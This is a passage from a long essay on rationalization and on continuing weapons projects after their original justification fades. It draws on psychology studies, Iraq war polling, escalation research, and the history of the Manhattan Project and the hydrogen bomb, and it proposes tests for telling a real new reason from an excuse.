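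The number is a little misleading, because only three of the 53 students were in the position the study was about, condemning the couple after losing every reason for doing so. Two of those three revised something. Three people are too few to tell us what most people do when they have no reasons left, but finding so few suggests that it is hard to get anyone into that position.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) tried to replicate the original result in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, first in interviews and then on computers. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the work to China, India and a mainly Middle Eastern and North African group. The rates they found depend heavily on what counts as dumbfounding.

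| Study | Who took part | What counted as dumbfounding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royzman and colleagues, interviews | 28 US students | Saying at any point that they had no strong reason | 15 of the 21 who disapproved |
| Royzman and colleagues, surveys with follow-up interviews | 53 US students | Having no reason by their own standards and refusing to revise anything | 1 of 53 |
| McHugh and colleagues, 2017 interviews | 31 students and graduates in Ireland, four stories each | Admitting to having no reason | 17% of answers |
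| McHugh and colleagues, 2017 computer tasks | A college group and an online group | Admitting to having no reason | 20% and 16% |
| McHugh and colleagues, 2023 computer task | 181 Indians, four stories each | Admitting to having no reason | 11% to 26%, depending on the story |

In the Irish interviews, the sibling story dumbfounded 18 of the 31 people, counting those who could only repeat that it was just wrong. A story about a man who steals a drug to save his wife dumbfounded nobody. In a reply to Royzman, McHugh and colleagues reported that his way of ruling people out had a false exclusion rate of 50 per cent, compared with less than 10 per cent for their own stricter rule. They still found some dumbfounding under the stricter rule.

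Some people evidently keep a judgement while admitting that they can't support it. The computer tasks may inflate their number, because anyone who claimed to have a reason had to type it out, so saying "I can't think of a reason" was a quicker way to the next page.

A physicist on a weapons project would seldom run out of reasons as these students did. McHugh and colleagues note that people are generally good at rationalizing and can often avoid being dumbfounded, and the scientists at Los Alamos were quick, articulate and surrounded by others who wanted the same conclusion. Royzman's finding seems more useful here, because it describes people who refuse to change their minds when they don't believe the refutation. Some officials kept worrying about a German bomb after the Alsos mission's find at Strasbourg, perhaps because they doubted the papers, much as Royzman's participants doubted the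 interviewer's assurance that nobody in the story would be upset.

### Hearing the other side

*Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018) studied how people respond to reasons for the opposite choice, which is different from learning that their own reason is false. Participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and then decided again. Those who read only opposing reasons were more likely to switch, but the difference was small. In an early version of the work, 2 per cent of participants changed their decision on one dilemma and 5 per cent on the other. Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice as better.

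Some of this stubbornness is reasonable. A moral dilemma has reasons on both sides, and anyone who chose carefully had probably already considered the opposing ones. Nobody told the participants that their own reasons were mistaken, so they had met no defeater. The unequal ratings look more like bias, but someone who honestly thinks one side is stronger will naturally rate its reasons higher.

In a Duke University thesis, Rehren (2020) compared people's moral judgements on different occasions and found that new reasons couldn't easily explain the changes. If that holds more widely, a scientist's change of heart may have as much to do with tiredness or new friends as with arguments, and we should be cautious when someone describes it years later as a conclusion they reasoned their way to.

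### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

In 1980 the psychologists Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave people two short case histories of firefighters. For some readers, the successful firefighter liked taking risks and the unsuccessful one was cautious, and for others it was the other way round. The psychologists then told the readers that the case histories were fictitious. Royzman and colleagues recount that this had only a "minimal" effect. People went on thinking that risk-takers made better or worse firefighters, depending on which cases they had read.

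Some participants also had to write down why the connection might exist. This made the belief harder to dislodge, probably because people can easily explain either version (bold firefighters go in to save a child, or careful ones survive to fight more fires), and the explanation still makes sense after the cases that inspired it have been discredited. In a later experiment, Anderson found that asking people to explain how the opposite might be true made them less attached to the first theory.

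Two fictitious firefighters are weak evidence for any belief, and the participants had no better information. They also had nothing to lose by answering carelessly. The broader effect seems real but smaller than the experiment suggests. In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies of people who had read false information and then a correction. On average, the false information still had a small influence after the correction.

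The leaders of the American project had done the most to explain how Germany might build a bomb. By 1944 Compton and his colleagues had believed for years in a detailed and plausible account of a German programme, based largely on what they would have done themselves. Someone who believed that account could easily read new evidence as a sign that the Germans were hiding something, as Oppenheimer did with the German paper that March. But fears that have been explained at length are sometimes right, and caution was sensible as long as the evidence was incomplete. Anderson's exercise of writing a page on how the Germans might have failed would have suited them.

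### The war in Iraq

The American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is a closer parallel, because the US government justified it largely by a threat that turned out not to exist. It told the public that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. American inspectors searched for a year and a half after the invasion and reported in autumn 2004 that Iraq had had no stockpiles of such weapons. In a Washington Post poll in summer 2003, 69 per cent of Americans also thought it at least somewhat likely that Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi president, was personally involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush said that September that he had no evidence of this, and a national commission later found no sign that Iraq had cooperated in the attacks.

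For "There Must Be a Reason" (2009), the sociologist Monica Prasad and colleagues interviewed 49 voters, most of them Republicans, who had said in a survey around the time of the 2004 election that they believed Saddam Hussein was linked to the 11 September attacks. The interviewers showed them a report of the 9/11 Commission's finding and Bush's own denial. Almost none admitted to changing their minds. Several denied ever having believed in the link. Others disputed the evidence, or ignored the question of 11 September and justified the war differently, for example by saying that Saddam was dangerous and the United States would have had to deal with him sooner or later.

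Some of the voters assumed that the president would not have invaded without a good reason, and took the invasion as evidence that Iraq must have been involved. Prasad and colleagues called this inferred justification. Royzman and colleagues conceded that some of their students may similarly have expected the couple to suffer because they already thought the couple had done wrong. The voters' inference was especially tempting for those who trusted their government and knew that it had secret information. The scientists at Los Alamos trusted their superiors about Japan in much the same way.

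We can't tell from these interviews how common such reasoning was. Prasad and colleagues deliberately chose people who still held the false belief after a year of news reports against it, so they interviewed only the most stubborn cases. They had no comparison group, and few people like to back down when a stranger shows them newspaper cuttings that contradict them.

Brian Gaines, James Kuklinski and colleagues surveyed a less selected group, students at the University of Illinois, several times during 2003 and 2004. In their 2007 paper, "Same Facts, Different Interpretations", they found that supporters of both parties noticed that the searchers had found no weapons. Strong Republicans tended to say that Iraq had moved, hidden or destroyed them, while Democrats were more inclined to say that it had never had them. The war's supporters could accept the news and still think the original reason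 had been sound. The sample came from one university, and the surveys could show only that people's explanations matched their politics, not which came first.

Some supporters of the war repaired the old reason by saying that the weapons were in Syria, while others gave a substitute rationale, that Iraqis deserved to be free. Kalinin's false summary for the Kremlin was also a repair. A repair makes a factual claim about the old threat that someone can check, so it tends to get harder to maintain as searches find nothing, whereas a substitute doesn't depend on what the searches find.

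A poll from October 2004 suggests why the repairs were so popular. The Program on International Policy Attitudes at the University of Maryland asked Bush's supporters whether the United States should have gone to war if its intelligence agencies had concluded that Iraq was neither making weapons of mass destruction nor supporting al-Qaeda. Fifty-eight per cent said it should not have. By their own account, the absence of weapons would have defeated the case for war, but most of Bush's supporters believed that Iraq had had such weapons or a major programme to make them.

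Bush himself answered differently, saying in the summer of 2004 that he would still have invaded Iraq knowing what he knew by then. He could fairly point out that the government had mentioned other reasons before the war, including Saddam's cruelty to his own people. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told an interviewer in 2003 that officials had concentrated on weapons because they could all agree on that reason. A reason given from the start isn't strictly a substitute rationale, even if it is suspicious that it moved from third place to first.

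In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who called the invasion of Iraq the right decision fell from about seven in ten in the spring of 2003 to about four in ten by early 2008. The missing weapons were not the only likely cause, since thousands of Americans and far more Iraqis had died in the meantime. Most Republicans still said that the decision had been right.

### Accepting the facts

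In a 2010 experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, students read a mock news article about Iraq, some with a correction saying that inspectors had found no weapons. Conservatives who read the correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had had them. This became known as the backfire effect, and for some years many people took the result as proof that correcting a false belief makes it stronger.

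Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), with five experiments covering more than 10,000 Americans and 52 political topics. They showed people a misleading claim by a politician, gave some of them a correction, and asked what they believed. They found no topic on which corrections reliably backfired. On the whole, people moved towards the facts, even when the facts embarrassed their own side. In an early version of the paper, corrections backfired only on the topic of Iraqi weapons, and that effect disappeared when Wood and Porter asked the question more simply.

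Nyhan and Reifler accepted the failure and joined Wood and Porter in a further study, published in 2020. They showed people corrections of claims Donald Trump had made during the 2016 campaign, including one that crime was rising steeply. His supporters largely accepted the corrections but liked him just as much afterwards.

Together with the interviews with Iraq voters, this shows fairly clearly that only a minority, though a noticeable one, insist on a false claim when others correct them. Far more people accept the correction and keep the attitude that the false claim had seemed to support. The corrections probably worked better than they would in a quarrel, because they came from calm strangers and readers lost nothing by believing them. Still, I expect most physicists would have believed the news about Germany, as Rotblat did, if somebody had shown them the evidence.

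### Spending more on a failure

A scientist who accepts that the rival threat has faded still has to decide what to do next. The psychologist Barry Staw studied this kind of decision in his 1976 paper "Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy". He asked 240 business students to play an executive in a company with two main divisions. Half chose which division should receive $10 million for research and development. The others learned that a predecessor had already chosen. Everyone then read that the funded division had done either well or badly over the next five years, and split another $20 million between the two divisions.

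Students who had chosen a division themselves and seen it do badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave about $8 million to $9.5 million on average. Staw thought the students were trying to justify their earlier decision. Researchers call this escalation of commitment. The term covers more than the sunk-cost error, since people may also persist to save their reputations or prove themselves right.

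After good news, students who had chosen a division gave it hardly more than students who had inherited the choice. This counts against the more innocent explanation for their generosity after bad news, which is that they presumably thought the division the better prospect, and it might well have needed more money when it was in trouble. Other researchers have had mixed results with the experiment. For example, J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues found no such effect in 1993 when they tried it with marketing decisions.

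Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled 35 years of this research in a 2012 meta-analysis, "Cleaning Up the Big Muddy". They confirmed that people tend to escalate their commitment more when they are personally responsible for the original decision. They sorted the causes into features of the project, the psychology of the person deciding, social pressures and the structure of the organization. Researchers had studied the first two much more than the last two, which probably matter most in government weapons programmes.

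Staw and two colleagues later found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in a nine-year study of 132 Californian banks. The banks were more likely to recognize and write off bad loans after their senior managers had changed. The new managers hadn't made the loans, so they had less reason to pretend that the borrowers would pay. Nixon similarly had less reason to defend the biological weapons programme when he reviewed it, because he hadn't started it.

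### Physicists are not business students

Escalation research is an imperfect fit for the Manhattan Project. The students in Staw's study were putting money into something that was failing, but the bomb project was succeeding. Although its purpose had gone, its calculations, factories and test preparations were going better every month, so a physicist at Los Alamos would have seen nothing wrong in the daily work. Responsibility was also unevenly spread. Groves and the officials who had authorized the spending had a great deal to justify, while a junior physicist had only his own decision to join, which he could defend by saying that the German threat had looked real in 1943.

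The physicists had more at stake than the people in most of these experiments. According to *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the field, the evidence that people reason towards the conclusions they want comes mostly from judgements about themselves, such as how clever or healthy they are. A student has no personal interest in whether two imaginary siblings did wrong. A scientist who asks whether the bomb still has a purpose is also asking whether his last two years of work had one, so he should be under more pressure to find that it does. But he also has months to think instead of twenty minutes, and colleagues who may raise the question if he doesn't.

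Participants in an experiment can also act on a change of mind just by ticking a different box. Acting on one was much riskier for a physicist, and some of Rotblat's colleagues feared for their careers. A researcher who counted only resignations would have recorded those colleagues as unmoved by the refutation.

Secrecy is the largest difference between these studies and Los Alamos. The researchers made sure every participant heard the refutation, but many Los Alamos scientists did not hear it, so we can't infer from their staying through the winter of 1944 how they would have responded. Only what they did after the German surrender can be compared with the experiments.

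New leaders don't always help, either. Harry Truman became president on 12 April 1945, when Roosevelt died, and Stimson and Groves briefed him fully on the bomb two weeks later. He had made none of the earlier decisions, and the race with Germany was over. Judging by the Californian banks, he should have been well placed to reconsider. But his advisers were the people who had been running the project, and nobody asked him whether it should continue. Groves later described Truman's decision as essentially one not to upset the existing plans.

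## How can one tell a real new reason from a rationalization?

The people who briefed Truman on the bomb in April 1945 could offer him good arguments for finishing it. He couldn't have told from the arguments alone whether they were his advisers' actual reasons for continuing, because someone who is rationalizing can use exactly the same words as someone who means them. To tell the two apart, we need to know what rationalizing involves.

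### Looking for an excuse

On the usual account, rationalization is a mismatch between the justification people offer for something and what really explains it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, cite Audi (1985), in *Rationalization and rationality*, among others, for this account. They add that something with no bearing on the truth, such as self-interest, makes a person favour a conclusion and then biases the search for reasons to support it. The person has to accept those reasons at least half sincerely, so a deliberate lie, such as Kalinin telling the Kremlin that his inspectors had found an American germ weapons programme, doesn't count.

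Schwitzgebel and Ellis give the example of Dana, whose newspaper seller accidentally includes a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She tells herself that anyone who can't count shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that he sold her wet ones last week, and she keeps the money. If she had seen a stranger do this, she would have thought it plainly wrong. To detect such cases, Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest asking whether Dana would have stuck to her conclusion without these excuses, and whether she would have found them good enough if she hadn't wanted the money. They treat the answers as signs of rationalization, not as its definition, because even biased people sometimes give up when they can't find a passable excuse, and a habitual rationalizer may hit on a reason that would convince anybody.

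Running out of excuses can change what people do. In a reply to an article by the Harvard psychologist Fiery Cushman, Ellis and Schwitzgebel point out that people also rationalize before they act, and that Dana might have returned the money if she hadn't been able to think of an excuse. Someone who works on a weapon keeps deciding to continue, so an excuse invented after joining still comes before most of the work. Refuting one excuse may have no effect, but the person may stop if the next three are refuted too.

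Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion is often legitimate. If a group of ice cream manufacturers published a study showing that ice cream adds three years to your life, you would be right to assume that it had a flaw and go looking for it. *A Theory of Rationalization* (2015) gave a four-part definition that required only that the causes of a belief be very different from the grounds the person gives for it. That could include a mathematician who trusts a reliable hunch and finds the proof later. Schwitzgebel and Ellis later required a distorting influence, which excludes the mathematician's case.

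Philosophers disagree about how much the rationalizer knows. Schwitzgebel and Ellis think that people mostly don't notice the bias, so a person can be rationalizing while conscientiously weighing both sides. D'Cruz (2014), in *Rationalization as performative pretense*, argues that rationalizers know their reasons don't establish the conclusion and are in a sense acting as if they did. If D'Cruz is right, a blunt question from a friend may be enough to make them stop. But on Schwitzgebel and Ellis's view, the person will answer the friend honestly and be mistaken, so we need evidence beyond the answer.

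### The case for rationalizing

Rationalizing makes people more confident than they should be, and it makes arguing with them futile. If someone tells you that they believe A because of B, you should be able to change their mind by showing that B is false. But if B is a rationalization, they will look for another reason to believe A, because B was never why they believed it. Rationalizers do the same when they examine their own reasons and find one to be false.

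In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) thinks that people rationalize so often that it must be useful. Instinct, habit and custom guide much of what we do, and they contain lessons that nobody has put into words. In Fiji, for example, custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood. Most of it is toxic, though the people who keep the custom don't know precisely why it is dangerous. A mother may avoid a fish because everyone else does, then tell herself that she avoids it because it is harmful. She didn't have that reason when she acted, but her new belief is true and useful. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction".

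He admits that rationalizing would be counterproductive if our actions came only from sound reasoning or plain mistakes, because it would turn each mistaken action into mistaken beliefs. His defence therefore depends on how wise the underlying habit is. Fijian mothers had generations to learn which fish made their babies ill, whereas nobody in 1945 had any experience of atomic bombs. The habit of finishing what you start makes sense for people who build houses, but it gave the physicists little guidance on whether to finish a weapon.

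The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, in another reply to Cushman, suggest that rationalizing helps people act effectively by keeping them from wavering, whether or not what they come to believe is true. That would benefit a physicist with doubts only if the work ought to go on. Jesse Graham, also replying, points out that groups rationalize together. A shared story about why the group was right can make its members loyal and orderly at the expense of the truth.

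Summers (2016), in *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc*, a summary of a paper he published the following year, gives a better defence. When we offer a reason for something we have done, we endorse it as a good reason in general, which puts some pressure on us to act on it consistently. It may even become our real reason. Suppose a man gives up meat because his best friend has, but tells people that his objection is ethical. Over time he may be persuaded by his own argument and avoid meat on ethical grounds. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a similar process, which they call basis shifting. Someone starts with a biased opinion, then happens to find good grounds for it, and these replace the bias as the basis for the opinion. A physicist who used the war with Japan as an excuse in March 1945 might, by June, have been sincerely working to end that war. So the tests should identify what is keeping a person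 on the project now, regardless of how they first came to the reason.

As Schwitzgebel (2007) notes in *What is "Rationalization"?*, even a sound justification can be a rationalization, so the tests don't show whether the reason is good. But exposing a rationalization removes a reason for trusting the person who offered it. Few of us can check for ourselves whether a weapon would end a war, so we rely on people who have looked into it, and we can't rely on them if they were only looking for an excuse.

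A single answer seldom shows that someone is rationalizing. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a 2002 experiment by Gordon Hodson, John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner, in which people assessed college applicants. Participants who had scored high on a measure of racial prejudice tended to say that test scores mattered more when a black applicant had excellent school results but poor test scores, and that school results mattered more when a black applicant had good test scores but mediocre school results. Either opinion is defensible alone, and only comparing them raises suspicion. The five tests below also compare the person's reason with what they would say or do if something were different.

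### Would you join today?

The fresh-start test is to ask whether the new reason would lead someone not yet involved to join today. A newcomer has no years of work to justify and no friends on the project to let down, so a reason that would persuade a newcomer probably doesn't depend on those things. Feynman could have asked himself this on the day Germany surrendered, without access to any secret files.

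The simple form of the test is too strict, because finishing a project can cost much less than starting it. In the earlier example, a use worth 40 did not justify starting a project that cost 100, but it did justify spending the last 30. The fair comparison is with someone who has just inherited the half-built project. This heir has spent nothing and has no earlier decision to defend, can complete the project for 30, and will be responsible for all the harm it does. If the heir would finish it, the founders may finish it too. The same correction applies to individuals. A physicist who already lives at Los Alamos gives up less by staying than a newcomer would by moving there, and is more useful right away, so the imagined newcomer should have the same skills, house and half-finished calculation.

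Even with this correction, the test is sometimes too easy to pass. Plenty of young physicists would have gone to Los Alamos in June 1945 for the company and the physics. A newcomer's willingness to join supports the stated reason only if that reason would be enough to bring them. The test can also be too hard on people with duties a newcomer lacks, like Rodin's squatter, who has to stay and put out the fire he started.

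### Did the reason come first?

If someone already held a reason before the original justification faded, they can't have invented it as a replacement. If a physicist had written to his sister in 1943 that he hoped the bomb would shorten the war with Japan, we would have good grounds for believing him when he said the same thing in 1945. Letters and minutes are much better evidence of people's earlier reasons than memory is. Some of the voters Prasad interviewed about Iraq denied ever holding beliefs they had reported in a survey.

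A late reason is grounds for suspicion, but it may still be honest, because circumstances change. The polio foundation took up birth defects only after it had a vaccine. A scientist who first thought seriously about an invasion of Japan in the spring of 1945 may have been responding to news of the war.

Even a reason given early may not be the one people acted on. Governments often have many reasons for a project but would have started it for only one of them. Bush could truthfully say that officials had mentioned Saddam's cruelty before the invasion of Iraq, but this doesn't show that they would have invaded because of it. Dates can also be hard to interpret. Wilson's meeting at Los Alamos took place before Germany surrendered, but everyone there already expected the surrender, and a reason adopted when the old one is about to fail is hardly more trustworthy than one adopted the day after.

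### Has anything changed?

The conduct test is to ask whether people have changed what they do to suit their new reason. To apply it, we list what the new reason would require that the old one didn't, preferably before looking at what anyone is doing. For example, the baker who carried on with her second shop said that people at that end of town had nowhere to buy decent bread. If she means it, we should expect her to sell fresh loaves every morning at a price the neighbours can afford. If she fills the window with wedding cakes, we may doubt that this is her reason.

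Conduct is usually better evidence of a real new reason than words, because changing it requires giving something up and other people can see the change. This evidence is fairly strong for the Franck committee in Chicago, whose concern for the postwar world led it to oppose its employers' plans. It is weaker for Wilson's colleagues, because nobody adjusted the work to suit the deadline they had given themselves.

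The conduct test is useless when both reasons call for the same conduct. Beating Germany to the bomb and ending the war with Japan quickly both required physicists to work fast, so in June 1945 a physicist who had sincerely changed his purpose would have behaved like one who had stopped thinking. Junior staff also have little power to change a programme, so their conduct is weak evidence of their reasons. We can still ask whether people took an interest in the facts their new reason depended on. People who were building a bomb to end a war might have been curious about how the war was going, but Oppenheimer later said that he and his fellow advisers had known next to nothing about the military situation in Japan.

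Organizations can also change their conduct for show. A weapons laboratory that says it now works for peace can open a small office for disarmament studies and leave everything else as it was, so its budget is a better guide to whether its work has changed than its list of departments.

### What would end the new reason?

When someone offers a new reason for staying, we can ask them to name its defeaters, the findings that would make them give it up. This is similar to asking whether Dana would have found another excuse, but we can do it before anything has gone wrong, and other people can check the person's answer later. A good answer describes something that could really happen and that others would recognize if it did, such as "I'll leave if Japan offers to surrender on the terms we would accept after an invasion." "I'll leave if it turns out we're doing more harm than good" is a poor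 answer because the person who wants to stay will judge whether that has happened.

The test can be unfair to people who have several good reasons. Suppose a physicist stays both to end the war and to make sure that the United Nations knows about the bomb. If somebody convinces him that the United Nations will find out anyway, he should still stay, because ending the war is reason enough. To an observer, he looks like someone who finds a new excuse whenever he loses one. To tell the two apart, we can ask people at the start for all their reasons and what would defeat each one. If one reason is later defeated, the others on the list deserve more credit than a reason offered only afterwards.

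People may also name a good condition for abandoning their new reason and then ignore it, as Wilson's group seems to have done with its San Francisco deadline.

### Who else would accept it?

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2018) write in a blog post that rationalization, like crime, "requires a motive and an opportunity". The staff of a large project have plenty of motives, including their salaries, reputations, friends and enjoyment of the work. Forecasts about war and peace provide the opportunity, because they are so uncertain that almost any view can seem reasonable. The interest test is to ask whether someone with no career or money at stake would accept the new reason. Schwitzgebel and Ellis ask a similar question about Dana, which is whether she would have accepted her excuses if she hadn't wanted the money. They compare it to the philosopher Alfred Mele's test for self-deception, which relies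 on an impartial observer.

Consulting a real observer is better than imagining one. Schwitzgebel and Ellis review evidence that intelligence does little to stop people favouring their own side of an argument, and that most people think they are less biased than others. Someone who searches his conscience and finds no bias may end up more confident than before. Expertise in ethics doesn't seem to prevent this. When Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared professors' opinions on moral questions with their behaviour, the ethicists' opinions matched their conduct no better than other professors' did.

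Having an interest in a conclusion doesn't make it false, and sometimes the interest is itself a good reason. A physicist with a brother in the Marines had a strong interest in ending the war quickly, and his brother's life was worth saving. But interest does affect how much we learn when someone finds a reason. D'Cruz cites research showing that people ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they want to believe, and stop looking once they find enough evidence to allow it, but ask "Must I believe this?" about claims they don't want to believe, and search thoroughly for flaws.

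When a committed insider finds a reason to carry on with a project, the probability that a sound reason exists may barely rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 projects have lost their original justification and that a sound reason for carrying on exists in 40 of them. The insider finds some reason 95 per cent of the time when a sound one exists and 90 per cent of the time when none does. The insider therefore finds a reason in 38 of the 40 projects with a sound one and in 54 of the 60 without. A sound reason exists in 38 of those 92 cases, so the probability has risen only from 0.4 to about 0.41.

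Suppose that an impartial judge also finds a reason 95 per cent of the time when a sound one exists, but only 20 per cent of the time when none does. This judge finds a reason in 38 + 12 = 50 cases, and a sound reason exists in 38 of them, so the probability that one exists rises to 0.76. The same calculation works for an outsider who knows too little to spot half of the sound reasons, and for a hostile critic who rejects most of them.

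| Who looks (all figures illustrative) | Finds a reason when a sound one exists | Finds a reason when none exists | Probability of a sound reason if they find one | Probability if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed insider | 95% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Impartial judge | 95% | 20% | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Poorly informed outsider | 50% | 20% | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Hostile critic | 30% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.33 |

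The insider's approval is almost no evidence that a reason is sound, because it was nearly certain in advance. Adding more insiders doesn't help much. Even if ten of them approved a reason independently, the probability that it was sound would be only about 0.53, and colleagues' judgments are not independent. The critic's approval is the strongest evidence because it is so rare. Approval from an outsider who knows too little is still stronger evidence than the insider's, but his disapproval is weak evidence, since he would have missed half of the sound reasons anyway.

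Nobody knows the true rates for any real project. The calculation also applies only when all we know is that somebody has found a reason. If we can examine the reason ourselves, we should, because even a committed insider may have found a conclusive one.

### People who leave

People who leave a project also have interests, so their reasons deserve the same scrutiny as those of people who stay. We can ask whether they would turn the job down if it were offered today, and whether their doubts came before or after a quarrel with the boss. Rotblat does fairly well on timing and conduct, and worst on interest, since he had his own reasons for wanting to go home. He admitted that he might join such a project again if a similar threat arose, which is what we should expect from a man who really did leave because the threat had gone.

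Leaving usually means giving up a salary, a career or a circle of friends, so someone who leaves probably means what they say, though they may still be wrong. Leaving is much weaker evidence of sincerity when the person is going to a better job or was about to lose the old one. Alibek's resignation from the Soviet biological weapons programme was brave, but the state that employed him had just ceased to exist.

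Choosing also changes how much people value the options. Cushman describes experiments in which people choose between two things they value about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, and afterwards value the chosen one more and the other less. We should expect people who left a weapons project to think worse of it as the years go by, and people who stayed to think better of it. What they wrote at the time is therefore more useful than their later opinions.

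Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that concluding too quickly that others are rationalizing can itself be a rationalization, because it gives us an excuse to ignore them. Those who stay on a project have a motive to say that a departing colleague was homesick, and those who leave can tell themselves that everyone who stayed was ambitious. It is better to notice when people with a known bias speak against it. If someone who left in disgust admits that the project still has a good purpose, or someone who stayed admits that it no longer does, we should take them very seriously.

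### Writing down when to stop

All five tests are easier to apply to someone who wrote down their reasons at the start. A person who joins a project because of a rival can write down their exit conditions on the first day. These should include what they believe the rival is doing, what would show that the threat has gone, and when they will next check. A physicist who arrived at Los Alamos early in 1944 might have written something like this:

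> I am here because Germany may get the bomb first. If Germany surrenders, or I see good evidence that it has no serious programme, I will decide again whether to be here, as if I had just inherited my job. If nobody will tell me by Christmas what we know about the German programme, I will do the same.

The last condition is there because, under secrecy, a condition that depended only on hearing the news might never have taken effect. The note requires a new decision rather than a resignation because a good new reason may have appeared in the meantime. Feynman could easily have kept such a note in his desk and read it in May 1945.

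People can evade conditions they set for themselves by reinterpreting them. They can guard against this by leaving a copy with a friend, as far as secrecy allows, and keeping the old version after any change. Conditions can also be too easily met. The Strasbourg papers, for example, looked less conclusive a month after the Alsos mission found them. A physicist who had promised to resign at the first sign that the threat had faded would have had to leave before the doubts were settled, but one who had promised to reconsider could have waited a few weeks.

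Governments can do the same with money by making a project's funds lapse on a certain date, or after a certain event, unless someone outside the project renews them. The work then stops if nobody makes a decision, unlike the Manhattan Project, which continued by default. A lapse at the wrong moment could break up a team that the country still needs, but officials can reduce this risk by starting the review well before the funds lapse.

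The renewal should depend on people who know enough to judge and have nothing to lose by saying no. Such people are scarce in a secret programme, because almost everyone who understands it works on it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis tentatively suggest some remedies for biased reasoning that might help: declaring which conclusions one would rather avoid, writing in dialogue with a respected opponent, and seeking out colleagues who start from different views. They also mention making concrete predictions that could turn out false. Reviewers could ask a project's leaders to predict what the rival will do in the next six months, then check whether they were right.

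Reviewers also need to report to someone other than the people they are reviewing. The Franck committee's report reached Washington through Compton, who headed the committee's own laboratory and then sat on the panel that rejected the committee's advice.

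## Is "it will be built anyway" a reason to take part?

"It will be built anyway" is a natural successor to a rival-threat rationale because it keeps the prediction that others will build the thing without naming a rival, so no news about a particular rival can refute it. A physicist who writes "I am here because Germany may get the bomb first" knows what news would undermine his reason. If he had written "I am here because somebody will build this bomb anyway," Germany's surrender wouldn't affect his reason, since Britain, the Soviet Union or some country he hadn't thought of might still build one.

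"It will be built anyway" is a prediction, and such predictions sometimes fail. The United States spent about fifteen years and a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber. In 1958 an American trade magazine reported that the Soviet Union was already flying one, but it wasn't. Kennedy cancelled the American project in 1961, and no country has ever flown a bomber on nuclear power. The reactors were too heavy, and ballistic missiles did the job better. A person who says that somebody will build a weapon anyway should be able to name some things that could prevent it. The weapon may prove too difficult to build, people may stop wanting it, or the few countries able to build it may agree not to and check on each other.

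### Oppenheimer's explanation

On 2 November 1945, shortly after resigning as director, Oppenheimer told an association of Los Alamos scientists why he thought they had built the bomb (Oppenheimer, 1945, reprinted by the laboratory as *Farewell, Los Alamos*). He said the fear of an enemy bomb had worn off a little once it was clear the war would be won. Some people, he said, had been curious or wanted an adventure, and others had argued, as Wilson's group had, that the world ought to know what was possible and deal with it. He thought all these reasons were true, and that he had probably given every one of them himself.

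Then he set those reasons aside and said the real one was that the work was "an organic necessity". "If you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing," he said. In his view, scientists believe it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind as much power over it as possible.

Oppenheimer was talking about what scientists are like, although the remark sounds like a prediction that somebody would have built the bomb anyway. He said nothing at that point about what other countries would have done. As a claim about scientists it was false, since Rotblat had stopped eleven months earlier. Oppenheimer himself had recently advised the government against building a hydrogen bomb. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), the panel on which he sat with Fermi, Compton and the physicist Ernest Lawrence gave this advice in late September 1945, although it thought the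 bomb was probably feasible. Compton explained that they would rather lose a war than win it by using the bomb.

The appeal to discovery doesn't fit the atomic bomb very well either. Earlier in the speech, Oppenheimer said that the work had involved no revolutionary ideas, and that he didn't feel anyone had learned much from it in a deep sense. He also didn't think more bombs were inevitable. He said they would be cheap, and universal "if people wish to make them universal", and he proposed an international agreement under which nobody would make any. So he told the scientists that they couldn't have stopped the first bombs but governments could stop the next ones. Both claims might be true, but the first was certainly more comfortable for an audience that had made those bombs.

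### The hydrogen bomb

Two days before that speech, the physicist Edward Teller wrote to Fermi about the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". It would use an atomic bomb to set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, so the explosion would have no obvious size limit. Teller had worked on little besides the Super in the last year of the war. He told Fermi that if the bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and Americans could only delay it by some years.

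Teller named no rival, so this is almost purely an argument from inevitability. He evidently didn't think it was enough, because he also argued for the work itself, saying that international control would be more stable if people knew the full extent of the danger.

Work on the hydrogen bomb went slowly until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Teller, Lawrence and the physicist Luis Alvarez then pressed for an all-out programme. *Opposition to Development*, a short history on the website Atomic Archive, reports that they argued the hydrogen bomb was inevitable, and that it would be immoral to deny it to Americans when the Soviet Union was likely to make one. Supporters of the weapon could now point to a rival again. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949), Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear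 weapons work, warned that if America gave up the weapon, the Soviet government could easily become its only owner. Senator Brien McMahon, in a letter since published by the State Department, pointed out that Western intelligence had just misjudged the date of the Soviet atomic bomb by three years. He thought the United States dared not assume that Soviet scientists weren't working on the hydrogen bomb as fast as they could.

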